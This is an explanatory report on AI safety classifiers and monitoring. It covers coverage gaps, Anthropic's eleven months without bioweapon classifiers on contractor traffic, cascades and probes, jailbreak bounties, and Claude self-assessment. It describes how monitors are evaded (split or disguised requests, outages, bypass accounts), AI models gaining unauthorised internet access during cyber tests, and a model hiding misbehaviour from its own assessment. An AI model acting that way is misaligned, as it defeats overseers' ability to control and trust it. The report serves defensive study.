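A classifier's recall covers only the requests it inspects, so even an accurate classifier protects poorly if much of the sensitive traffic bypasses it. At Anthropic, one mistaken software setting kept the company's biological-weapons classifiers from inspecting about 133 million exchanges over eleven months. Gaps can also arise without such a mistake, such as when an employee uses a personal chatbot account or a criminal divides an attack into requests that each look harmless.

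### Recall multiplied by coverage

Coverage, c, is the share of sensitive requests that the classifier inspects. If the classifier flags a share r of those, it catches c × r of all sensitive requests.

Suppose a company's staff send 10,000 requests containing private data each month, and 80% of them go through the gateway, where the classifier has a recall of 95%. The classifier catches 7,600 requests and misses 400, while the other 2,000 go straight to outside services. This means 76% of the requests are caught, and the classifier's misses are only a sixth of the 2,400 that aren't. Raising recall to 99% would catch 320 more requests a month, but raising the share that goes through the gateway to 90% would catch 950 more.

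Raising recall can also reduce coverage. If the company lowers the threshold to catch more, false alarms become more common and some staff will switch to tools the classifier doesn't cover. The engineer who switched to GLM 5.3 after Claude Code's safeguards stopped a security check did much the same. If recall in the example rose to 98% but coverage fell to 75%, overall protection would drop to 73.5%.

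The coverage figure has to be based on sensitive requests, which are harder to count than total requests. A company might send 95% of its AI traffic through the gateway and still have low coverage if the remaining 5% comes from its legal department.

### Eleven months without biology classifiers

AI companies pay large numbers of people to talk to their models and rate the answers, then use the ratings in training. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic disclosed that its biological-weapons classifiers had not run on any traffic from the platforms it uses for this work. This gap lasted from May 2025, when it first deployed models with these safeguards, until April 2026. These classifiers block requests instead of rerouting them, but the same fault would disable a safety router.

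According to Constantin's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), about 50,000 people had access through the platforms, and most could hold open-ended conversations with a model. Outside vendors vetted them, but many of those vendors had no screening that could have stopped even the less sophisticated attackers Anthropic worries about. Anthropic concedes that such an attacker could probably have got a job at one of the vendors, for example as a red-teamer (someone paid to try to make a model misbehave).

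The cause was a software setting that Anthropic meant only for internal use. It turned off the blocking and also stopped the system from recording flagged traffic or sending it to reviewers. The records would therefore have contained no flags from the contractors, whether or not any of them had asked something dangerous.

Anthropic still had the conversations, so it searched them afterwards. It used Claude Sonnet 5 to check every message from human users for harmful biological content, and the model marked 1,197 transcripts as high-risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same systems, and 378 came from red-teaming. Anthropic's staff read the other 62 and found no misuse that had given an attacker practical help, according to *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), a post on an engineering blog.

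The result is reassuring, but it doesn't rule out misuse. Sonnet 5 was itself acting as a classifier, and neither Constantin nor the blog post gives its recall. It searched only the human side of each conversation, so it could easily have missed an innocent-looking question that drew a dangerous answer. The red-teaming label is also weak evidence of innocence, since Anthropic says an attacker could have got access through that kind of job.

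Anthropic rates the current biological risk as low but not negligible. Its February assessment did not consider the contractor platforms, and it has since changed that rating from "very low" to "low". It is mainly concerned that similar gaps may exist elsewhere. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi thinks this is the right concern. If someone reported getting past the classifiers, thezvi would see a good chance that they had gone around them instead of finding a jailbreak.

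The engineering blog suggests several ways to find such gaps sooner. A switch that turns off blocking should not affect logging. A separate service could also record each request as it arrives, and an automatic check could flag any request that has no classifier verdict. Operators could also regularly send test requests that the classifier ought to flag, and treat the safeguard as broken if one gets through.

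The test requests have to take the same route as the traffic they are meant to protect. If Anthropic had sent them only through its public app, the classifiers could have flagged every test request for eleven months while the contractors' messages went unchecked.

### Access without the usual safeguards

The Risk Report also describes a smaller gap involving contractors. A few of them found an exploit that gave them an API key for unrestricted conversations with Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic reviewed the logs and considers the risk low. thezvi agrees that the contractors probably weren't working on biological weapons, and would worry much more that they were using the model for distillation.

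Testers deliberately run some requests without safeguards to learn what a model can do without them. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes four cybersecurity evaluations in which Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to the open internet. All four used a test environment from the same outside partner and ran without the safeguards of released models. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts to find them, and didn't discover one January case until August.

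These incidents show how long a problem can last when nobody is checking the traffic. They don't show that classifiers would have stopped the models, since the test environment was also supposed to keep them off the internet. Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it has extended its monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier models as agents. It is also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections, and has asked outside testers to commit to a set of safety practices.

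### Staff who use other AI services

In an ordinary company, the simplest gap is that employees can use AI services outside the gateway. They might prefer another model, find the gateway slow, or still want an answer after the classifier wrongly flagged their request. Blocking chatbot websites on the office network helps, but employees can still reach them from a personal phone using mobile data.

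The gateway's logs can't show how often staff bypass it, because they record only the requests that pass through. A company can look for visits to AI services in its network records, but it will miss those made on private devices. It can also ask staff, but they may not want to admit breaking a rule. Any estimate of the share of requests that reach the classifier is therefore likely to be much less certain than the classifier's measured recall.

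Putting the check on the provider's side closes part of the gap. Anthropic's *Inference hooks overview* describes a feature that sends every prompt to a server run by the customer, which replies "allow" or "deny" before Claude starts to answer. Because the check runs in Anthropic's infrastructure, it needs no software on employees' devices, so it should still work when someone opens a work account on a private phone.

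The feature covers only Anthropic's enterprise products, so an employee who pastes a customer's letter into a personal account or another company's chatbot avoids the check. According to Anthropic's *Inference hooks*, companies can connect the data-loss prevention servers their other tools already use. That makes it easier to apply the same rules to several services, as long as the company knows which services its staff use.

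### Content that arrives after the check

A request can also become sensitive after the classifier has approved it. Suppose a clerk asks an assistant to summarise the latest customer complaint. The request contains no personal data, so the router chooses an outside model. The model then uses a tool to fetch the complaint, which includes the customer's name, account number and medical history. If the gateway checked only the clerk's request, these details reach the outside provider without inspection.

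To prevent this, the gateway has to check again each time before new content reaches the model. Anthropic's classifiers for Fable 5 do so, which is why a web page or file can trigger a flag. With inference hooks, the customer's server receives the conversation so far each time the system calls the model. A tool's result normally goes back to the model in a new call, so the server should receive it before the model does, and Anthropic lists tool responses among what customers can inspect.

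Teleskope, a data-security vendor, argues that a hook can stop an analyst from pasting in a customer record but can't stop the model from fetching the same record and repeating it. Anthropic documents only two kinds of check, one on the prompt and one on the model's tool calls. The tool-call check suggests that a hook might be able to stop the fetching, but neither check directly covers the text of the final answer.

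The check on tool calls matters because a tool can also send data out, as a model might do by putting a patient's name into a web search. Anthropic can have the customer's server inspect such a call before it runs, but only if the organisation has turned on that option. Otherwise, the search may already have happened by the time the server receives it.

### Harm spread over many requests

A classifier can check every request and still miss the harm if it evaluates each one separately. Someone preparing an attack might ask about a company's public servers on Monday, an error message on Tuesday and a file-copying script on Wednesday. A system administrator might ask all three questions too. The evidence of an attack is in the combination of requests, so a classifier that processes each one without the earlier ones can't detect it.

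Anthropic (2026) argues in its September threat intelligence report that AI does much more than write exploits for attackers, helping them work faster and more broadly at every stage of a cyberattack. One operation in that report targeted roughly 50 organisations (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*). An AI agent assigned attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen passwords and other credentials from one session to the next. A classifier looking at one agent's task would have seen only a small part of the operation.

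A monitor can combine weak evidence from many requests into strong evidence. Suppose one user in a million is malicious, and malicious users are twice as likely as harmless ones to send a certain kind of request. After one such request, the chance that the user is malicious is only about two in a million, which is too low to justify flagging it. If 20 such requests each provided independent evidence, the chance would rise to about 51%, because doubling the odds 20 times multiplies them by about a million.

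One person's requests tend to resemble one another, so 20 of them are much weaker evidence than the calculation assumes. A monitor therefore has to look for combinations that are unusual even for a system administrator, which requires a record of earlier requests.

### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Keeping that record conflicts with many businesses' wish for an AI provider that promises to store nothing. Anthropic considers it insufficient to check each interaction separately, but many customers, especially in regulated industries, found its 30-day retention policy hard to accept. In September 2026, the company announced a compromise in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, and the system was in public beta by late November.

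The customer stores its conversations in its own cloud account, where it can control the encryption keys and access rules. Automated systems then analyse recent requests together in a rolling window. They look for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, signs of stolen credentials, and AI agents that go beyond their instructions, for example by breaking into an internal database.

When the system finds a suspicious pattern, it creates what Anthropic calls a Safety Case and makes it available to the customer's security team. The case contains no prompts or responses, so the team has to investigate using its own stored conversations. Pogorelec reports that staff at Anthropic and the cloud providers can't read the conversations, and that Anthropic doesn't use them to train models or classifiers. On Amazon Bedrock and Google's managed service, the cloud provider runs the safeguards and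 the data stays within its environment. OpenAI introduced a similar policy in August, according to the technology news site The Stack.

Very little public evidence shows how well the system works. Neither Anthropic's announcement nor Pogorelec's article gives a detection rate, a false-alarm rate or the number of cases found. The announcement includes praise from many large companies, but they spoke before the rollout and mostly welcomed the control over their data. Their approval may raise coverage, because firms that would have rejected 30-day retention can now accept monitoring, but it doesn't show how much misuse the monitoring catches.

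The design suits some threats better than others. If someone steals an employee's credentials, the employer has a strong reason to investigate an alert. But if the organisation itself is responsible for the misuse, the alert may go to the people behind it. The announcement doesn't say what would happen then, or whether the system can connect activity at two different customers. Someone who divides an attack between Anthropic and another provider would leave only part of the evidence with each.

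Until the new system was ready, Anthropic also let eligible customers use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with no data retention. By the company's own reasoning, checking their requests one at a time was not enough, so to keep those customers, it accepted weaker protection for a few months against misuse spread across multiple requests.

### When the classifier is down

When its classifier crashes or takes too long, a gateway must either fail open, sending the request to the model without inspection, or fail closed, blocking it. According to Anthropic's *Configure Inference hooks*, customers can choose either behavior and set the time limit for a verdict, which is five seconds by default and ten at most.

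Developers disagree about which default is better, and a programmer known as cdot65 has used both, in two plugins for Palo Alto Networks' AIRS security scanner. The plugin described in cdot65's *Fail Modes Guide* fails closed by default, which improves security but somewhat reduces availability. The one described in *Design Decisions* fails open, because cdot65 considers security scanning "a guardrail, not a gate" and finds it unacceptable for an infrastructure fault to block someone's work.

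On average, failing open only slightly reduces the share of sensitive requests caught. Suppose the classifier is unavailable for 0.1% of requests, or about 43 minutes a month if traffic is steady. Failing open reduces coverage to 99.9%, so a classifier with 95% recall catches 94.9% of sensitive requests instead of 95%. Failing closed avoids this reduction but blocks one request in a thousand, most of them harmless.

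That calculation assumes that failures are equally likely for sensitive and harmless requests. Long documents are likely to contain more private data, and they may also time out more often because they probably take longer to check. An attacker can wait for an outage, or try to cause one, before sending dangerous requests. If the system fails open, those requests go through unchecked, however high the classifier's recall is.

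Some failures also last much longer than a brief outage. The plugin that fails open does so even when it can't find its configuration file, so a faulty installation could let everything through until somebody noticed, much as Anthropic's internal-use flag did. If the plugin failed closed, users would complain and expose the missing file almost immediately. Failing closed wouldn't have exposed Anthropic's problem, though, if the software treated the flag as a valid instruction to skip the check.

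A third choice in safety routing is to send every request to the fallback model until the classifier recovers. The fallback is the local model for private data, so nothing leaves the organisation, and the less capable model for dangerous requests. Users still get answers, and the operator doesn't have to guess which requests are sensitive.

The main difficulty with sending every request to the fallback model during a classifier outage is capacity. If the classifier normally flags 5% of requests, the fallback model would receive 20 times its usual traffic. A small local server could fail under that load, so the operator would need spare capacity or a rule for which requests to refuse first.

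Failing closed is particularly bad for distressed users, because a person in crisis would get an error message. Sending everyone to the more careful model would be safer if that model could handle the traffic. Otherwise, an answer from the ordinary model would usually be better than none.

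## How is reliability measured, and what do further layers add?

High recall alone is weak evidence that a safety router is reliable. A credible test reports recall and the false-alarm rate at the same threshold, results on live traffic, results against testers who adapt to the classifier, and the uncertainty in each number. Adding a second classifier can greatly reduce false alarms and the amount of computing needed, but the benefit depends on how often both classifiers make mistakes on the same requests.

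### Recall at a stated false-alarm rate

Two tests of the same classifier can give very different recall if they use different thresholds. *How To Use Decision Models for Evals* (Husain and Saha, 2026) gives the example of a model that scores every failure 0.40 and every success 0.10. A threshold of 0.30 separates them perfectly, but the usual default of 0.50 catches no failures. Husain and Saha also tested six models on 100 logs from an AI agent that leases apartments, looking for errors such as failed bookings. Three of the models could reach 80% on both precision and recall, but only at suitable thresholds.

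They recommend five-fold cross-validation for choosing a threshold. The developer splits the labelled examples into five parts, picks the threshold that works best on four of them and tests it on the fifth, then repeats this until each part has been the test set once. Tuning and measuring on the same examples, as Sabnis did with 60 prompts, usually overstates performance.

A test of the whole router also has to cover what happens after the classifier's decision. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) argues that a safety claim is only as sound as the test behind it, and describes the basic question as whether the model did the right thing with a specific input. The inputs should include requests from people who mean no harm but could be harmed by a bad answer, such as a question about a drug dose.

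Suppose a tester sends 100 dangerous requests through a router. The classifier flags 90 and sends them to a fallback model, which gives harmful answers to 5. The main model receives the 10 that the classifier missed, refuses 6 and gives harmful answers to the other 4. The system has then given nine harmful answers, five of them to requests that the classifier flagged correctly. If the tester reported only the classifier's 90% recall, readers would not know how many harmful answers the system gave or which model gave them.

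Test requests should also resemble the ones the router will receive. In *From Evaluation to Guardrails*, Pakzad and Nissani (2026) argue that guardrails need the same scrutiny as the models they protect and should be tested in the context and language in which people will use them.

### The rule of three

A classifier that misses nothing in a test may still have a substantial miss rate. If the true miss rate is m and the test contains n independent sensitive requests, the chance of seeing no misses is (1 − m)ⁿ. Statisticians usually rule out any value of m that would make this chance less than 5%, so the highest value they can't rule out satisfies:

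(1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − m) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small m, ln(1 − m) is close to −m, so m is about 3/n. If a test of n cases finds no misses, the miss rate is therefore below about 3/n with 95% confidence, a result known as the rule of three.

| Miss rate to rule out | Cases needed with no misses | Cases needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 300 | about 470 |
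| 0.1% | about 3,000 | about 4,700 |
| 0.01% | about 30,000 | about 47,000 |

Few of the published tests are large enough to support strong claims. Even if all 600 queries in Dey's speed test had contained personal data and the classifier had found all of it, the true miss rate could still have been 0.5%. Fable 5's classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, an observed miss rate of 0.7%, but that result is also consistent with a true rate of about 1.9%.

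The rule assumes that the cases are independent. If a developer writes 30 requests and has a language model produce 100 variants of each, the test has 3,000 cases but may provide little more information than the original 30 requests. With 30 independent cases, the rule gives a limit of 10%. A good report therefore includes the number of separate sources, templates or authors the cases came from.

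The limit also applies only to the kind of request tested. An organisation that wants to show a miss rate below 0.1% in each of 25 languages needs about 75,000 cases, or 3,000 per language, because a perfect result in English is no evidence of the miss rate in Thai. Similarly, a test of 3,000 plainly worded requests can't establish a limit on the miss rate for disguised ones.

### Live traffic and testers who adapt

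In a shadow deployment, developers run a classifier on live traffic without letting it affect answers. This shows how many requests it would flag, and reviewers can check a sample of the flags to estimate precision. Recall is much harder to measure, because someone has to find the sensitive requests the classifier missed.

For example, suppose a classifier flags 1,000 requests out of a million, and 300 of the flags are correct. Reviewers then read 10,000 randomly chosen unflagged requests and find nothing sensitive. By the rule of three, up to 0.03% of the unflagged requests could be sensitive, or about 300 requests, so recall could be as low as 50%.

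Reviewers can use their time better by reading more requests that scored just below the threshold, where misses are probably more common. They can also let a stronger classifier choose what they read, but they will then overlook anything both classifiers miss.

A provider needs testers who actively try to get past the classifier, because neither live traffic nor a fixed set of test prompts shows what happens when someone changes their approach after each flag. To interpret the results, a reader needs to know how many testers there were, how long they worked, what tools they had and how much feedback they received. Clymer and colleagues propose measuring how many more hours an attacker needs because of the safeguards, which is useful here because it turns such a test into an estimate of risk.

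Human testing is slow, and a provider may retrain its classifier before the tests finish. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes an automated system for finding jailbreaks, which the company compared with the bug bounties it ran on its biological-weapons classifiers between April and September 2026. The company wanted the system to match or exceed what all the bounty participants could find together, and marked that goal complete in October.

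A major advantage of an automated tester is that it can repeat its attacks after every update. But Anthropic set the goal and judged the result itself. If its attacking system and its classifiers were trained on similar examples, both could also miss attacks that an outsider would find.

### Decision models and Red Hat's comparison

In autumn 2026, developers could start testing a new type of classifier called a decision model. Bennett (2026) explains in *Decision model benchmark* that it chooses among answers the developer lists in advance. It gives each answer a probability and writes no text, which makes it fast and cheap. The company TypeSafe released one called Jev on 15 September, and about ten other companies launched something similar within a few weeks.

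Red Hat compared Jev with its own guardrails on safety performance, cost and delay. *Benchmarking AI decision models against traditional guardrails* (Cyril et al., 2026) presents the choice for companies as a trade-off between the flexibility of having a language model judge each request and the reliability and portability of a guardrail. All three measures matter for routing because the classifier runs on every request and has to finish before the router can choose a model.

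Bennett compared eight decision models on detecting made-up statements, grading AI answers and choosing tools for an agent. The leading models had similar accuracy but differed in speed, price and sensitivity to wording. Most of them changed their verdicts when he phrased the question badly. None of these tasks involved sensitive requests, so the accuracy results don't apply to safety routing. Wording may well affect safety routers too, so an operator should test a decision model with the exact question the router will use.

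Jev runs on its developer's servers, so it has the same privacy problem as other cloud detectors. A company can avoid this by running Kev, an open copy, on its own machines. Jev also accepts only about 32,000 tokens at a time, which is enough for a clerk's question but not for some pasted documents.

### The arithmetic of a cascade

An operator can combine a classifier that uses little compute with a more accurate one in a cascade. The first classifier checks every request, and the second checks only those that the first flags. The router acts only if both flag the request.

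Suppose the first classifier has 99% recall and flags 5% of harmless requests. The second, stronger classifier flags 97% of the sensitive requests it receives and 1% of the harmless ones. Together they have a recall of 0.99 × 0.97, or about 96%, and a false-alarm rate of 0.05 × 0.01, or 0.05%. The table applies these rates to a million requests, of which 1,000 are sensitive.

| | Sensitive requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged | Precision |
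|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap classifier alone | 990 | 49,950 | 2% |
| Both classifiers | 960 | about 500 | 66% |

The stronger classifier misses 30 sensitive requests but removes 99% of the false alarms. It reads only about 51,000 requests, so if it costs 20 times as much per request as the cheap one, the cascade costs about a tenth as much as using the stronger classifier on everything.

The main weakness is that the stronger classifier can't correct the first classifier's misses, because it never receives them. If a disguise cuts the first classifier's recall from 99% to 50%, the cascade can catch at most half of the disguised requests, however good the stronger classifier is. Developers therefore set the first classifier's threshold very low and accept many more false alarms from it. OpenAI's two classifiers for GPT-5.3-Codex follow this pattern. If their separate recalls of 90% and 77.8%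 applied to the same traffic, the pair would catch about 70% of risky requests, although OpenAI measured the 77.8% on deliberately difficult prompts.

### When both classifiers make the same mistakes

The calculation above used the stronger classifier's error rates on the requests it actually receives. Developers often know only its rates on all traffic, and multiplying those by the first classifier's rates can be badly misleading. The harmless requests that reach the stronger classifier are the ones the first classifier flagged, such as a virologist's questions, and the stronger classifier is likely to flag them too.

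Suppose the stronger classifier flags 1% of all harmless requests and misses 3% of all sensitive ones. If its errors are independent of the cheap classifier's, the results barely change. But if the cheap classifier also flags every harmless request that the stronger one flags, the cascade's false-alarm rate rises 20-fold, from 0.05% to 1%.

The effect on misses depends on how the operator combines the verdicts. In a cascade, the operator acts only if both classifiers flag a request. The operator can instead run both classifiers on every request and act if either one flags it. The next table compares the two arrangements on the same million requests. "Overlapping" means that the two classifiers' errors coincide as much as possible.

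| The router acts if | Errors | Misses (of 1,000) | False alarms (of 999,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both flag the request | Independent | 40 | about 500 |
| Both flag the request | Overlapping | 30 | about 10,000 |
| Either flags the request | Independent | 0.3 | about 59,400 |
| Either flags the request | Overlapping | 10 | about 50,000 |

In a cascade, overlapping errors slightly reduce the number of misses but greatly increase false alarms. If either flag is enough, overlapping errors multiply the number of misses by more than 30.

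The same reasoning applies to safeguards of different kinds. Anthropic describes its classifiers as one layer alongside access controls, the model's safety training and monitoring after the fact. Each can stop some misuse that the others let through, so their combined protection resembles the "either" rows. Two classifiers trained on the same examples are likely to miss more of the same cases than a classifier and an identity check, which rely on different information.

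### The next generation of constitutional classifiers

Anthropic used a cascade to reduce the computation its constitutional classifiers need. In the first Constitutional Classifiers study, separate classifiers checked requests and answers. Cunningham and colleagues found that attackers could get past this design by scattering a harmful request through a longer text or having the model disguise its answer. They replaced the separate classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads each answer together with its request to make disguised answers easier to recognise.

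The researchers then tried two cascades. In one, a small exchange classifier passed about 10% of traffic to a larger one. In the other, designed for production, the first check is a linear probe, which works on the protected model's own internal activity. As a model processes a token, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. The probe multiplies these by learned weights and adds up the results:

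score = σ(w · a + b)

Here, a is the list of activations, w the learned weights, b a constant, and σ a function that converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. During training, the researchers averaged the totals over 16 tokens so that one odd word would not trigger a flag.

The probe adds almost no computation because it uses activations the model has already computed. For a model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe would need about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion operations, or roughly 21,000 times as many.

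When the probe's score is high enough, a separate classifier reads the exchange. The system then combines the two scores, weighting the probe's at 55% and the classifier's at 45%. The probe therefore still affects the verdict after passing a request on, unlike the first classifier in the simple cascade described above.

The table compares the four systems. Paid testers tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got answers to more than five of them, with at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give.

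| System | Relative computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities | Live requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two exchange classifiers | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The system with the probe uses about one-fortieth as much compute as the single exchange classifier. In a shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in December 2025, the probe sent about 5.5% of requests on for further checking, and the whole system would have refused 0.05%.

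The improvement in refusals is smaller than it first appears. Cunningham and colleagues compare their final system's 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% in the first study, but their own version of the older design refused only 0.073% of requests. Their two intermediate systems refused less than the final one. A 0.05% rate is still 500 refusals per million requests. If one request in a million were dangerous, at least 99.8% of those refusals would be false alarms.

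The evidence that the final system is harder to break is also weaker than the ranking suggests, since it rests on a single vulnerability. If the final system were as vulnerable as the oldest one, testers would find an average of 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, and they would find one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The systems also protected different models, and the researchers changed the questions and rewards between some tests.

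Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system without finding a universal jailbreak. Participants in the bounty for its predecessor, a cascade of two exchange classifiers, didn't find one either, but experts outside the bounty did, with considerable effort and automated tools. The bounty therefore made the earlier system look more robust than it was, and testing could have done the same for the final system.

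Attacks that get past a classifier may also make the model's answers worse. Under two attacks that scattered the request and disguised the answer, Claude Opus 4's score on a graduate-level science test fell from 74% to 32% under one and 49% under the other. The gap between the two scores suggests that a better attack could preserve more of the model's ability.

### Why a probe is a useful partner

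A probe uses the larger model's processing of a request, so it may detect a disguised danger that a small separate classifier misses.

Cunningham and colleagues tested this on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from jailbreak attempts. The probe alone was nearly as robust as a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, with attacks succeeding about 1.4% of the time. Combining the probe with that classifier worked better than combining two classifiers, even though the two classifiers used more compute. The probe's scores were less correlated with the classifier's than the two classifiers' scores were with each other, so the probe was more likely than a second classifier to catch attacks the first one missed.

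The researchers chose the weights for each pair on the same exchanges they used to measure its performance, which tends to overstate that performance. The bias is probably small, because equal weights worked almost as well. The probe also flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

Claude Opus 5 uses a similar design for cybersecurity. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, a probe reads the model's activations on every request and passes anything it flags to a second model, which checks both the request and the answer. Flagged exchanges fall back to Opus 4.8, but this happens less often than on Fable 5. Some of the difference is due to policy, because Anthropic lets Opus 5 scan source code for vulnerabilities but restricted this on Fable 5 at launch.

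The results for Sonnet 4.5 aren't a reliable guide to Opus 5. A probe's weights fit the activations of one model, so developers have to train and test a new probe for each model. Also, the earlier tests were about weapons of mass destruction, where harmless requests are easier to separate from harmful ones than in security work.

This kind of probe suits dangerous requests better than private ones because it can't produce a score until the protected model has started to process the request. If that model belongs to an outside company, the probe, like an output check, comes too late to protect private data.

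### Self-assessment after the answer

In what Zhang and colleagues call self-assessment, the system adds a short instruction after each reply that prompts Claude to check the conversation. Claude states whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused, and gives a one-sentence reason. 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), a Chinese news article about the method, reports that users don't see this exchange and that it doesn't become part of the later conversation.

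The check takes little extra computing because it reuses results the model still has in memory from processing the conversation. 凤凰网 reports that it adds less than 2% to the computing required, compared with nearly a quarter for some separate classifiers.

Anthropic trained Claude to do this in two steps. First, a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, applied the full safety rules to conversations and wrote assessments that Claude learned to imitate. Reinforcement learning then rewarded Claude for correct flags, categories and priorities. When the researchers removed all examples of cyberattacks or fraud from the training data, recall in the missing category hardly fell. Claude had apparently learned something more general than a list of forbidden topics, which may help it recognize new kinds of misuse.

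More capable models also did much better. Across four models of different sizes, recall at a 1% false-alarm rate rose from about 16% for the smallest to 96% for the largest. This supports the argument in the blog post *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* that detecting misuse is a capability, so stronger models should be better at it. The same post points out that outsiders can't test the monitoring systems of the leading AI companies, and calls for more research on how robust such systems are.

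### What the 78% measures

Zhang and colleagues compared self-assessment on Claude Fable 5 with a stronger classifier. At a 1% false-alarm rate, self-assessment caught 78% of the conversations that the classifier had marked as possibly harmful. Among those marked as high priority, it caught 94%. These figures measure agreement with the stronger classifier, which also makes mistakes.

Suppose the stronger classifier catches 80% of harmful conversations and all its flags are correct. Self-assessment catches 78% of the conversations it flags, or 62% of all harmful conversations. The true recall of self-assessment is therefore between 62% and 82%, depending on how many of the harmful conversations missed by the stronger classifier it catches. The lower figure is more likely if the two make similar mistakes, which is plausible because Claude learned the task from a stronger model's assessments.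 凤凰网 notes that a blind spot in the teacher can carry over to the student.

The measured false-alarm rate, by contrast, can be too high. If self-assessment correctly flags a harmful conversation that the stronger classifier missed, the comparison counts it as a false alarm. Reviewers would have to read a sample of these disagreements to find out which system was right.

A 1% false-alarm rate produces too many flags for people to read one by one. Anthropic therefore groups the flags by organisation each day and passes accounts with several high-priority flags to its safety team. This works well for large-scale misuse. 凤凰网 reports that the method revealed more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse from a single customer. A monitor that caught only 1% of them would still have flagged about a thousand. Someone who needs only one dangerous answer is much harder to catch this way,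 and will already have it by the time the flags are assessed.

### A deceived model reviewing itself

The most serious objection to self-assessment is that a prompt that has fooled the model once may fool it again. O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, points out that small separate classifiers may be unable to understand a complicated conversation, but they haven't already been fooled by the prompt that fooled the main model. Self-assessment assumes that the same model will recognize the deception after answering.

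There is reason to think it sometimes will, because the model now has a different question to answer and its own complete response to examine. The misuse that self-assessment has uncovered since June also shows that this method can catch conversations that separate classifiers miss.

However, the 78% doesn't show how well self-assessment works when the model has been deceived. The harmful conversations may include many that Claude refused, and those should be easy to flag because Claude has already recognised the problem. Suppose 60% of them were refusals, and self-assessment flagged 95% of those. To reach 78% overall, it would need to flag only about 53% of the conversations in which Claude helped. Since each assessment records whether Claude refused, Anthropic could report recall separately for the two groups.

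A test of self-assessment as a live block gives some support to the objection. 凤凰网 reports that it reduced the success rate of attacks only from 79% to 54%, so about two-thirds of the attacks that would have worked still did. This is partly because attackers can see which attempts a live block catches and adjust the next one. Anthropic therefore uses self-assessment where attackers can't see the results.

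O'Shei recommends combining self-assessment with fixed controls that the model can't get around. The two should fail in fairly different cases, since a rule that, for example, keeps all requests from a patient-records system on a local model doesn't depend on anyone's judgement of the conversation. An independent check would matter even more if a future model learned to deceive its developers, because a model that hid something in its answer could also lie in its assessment.
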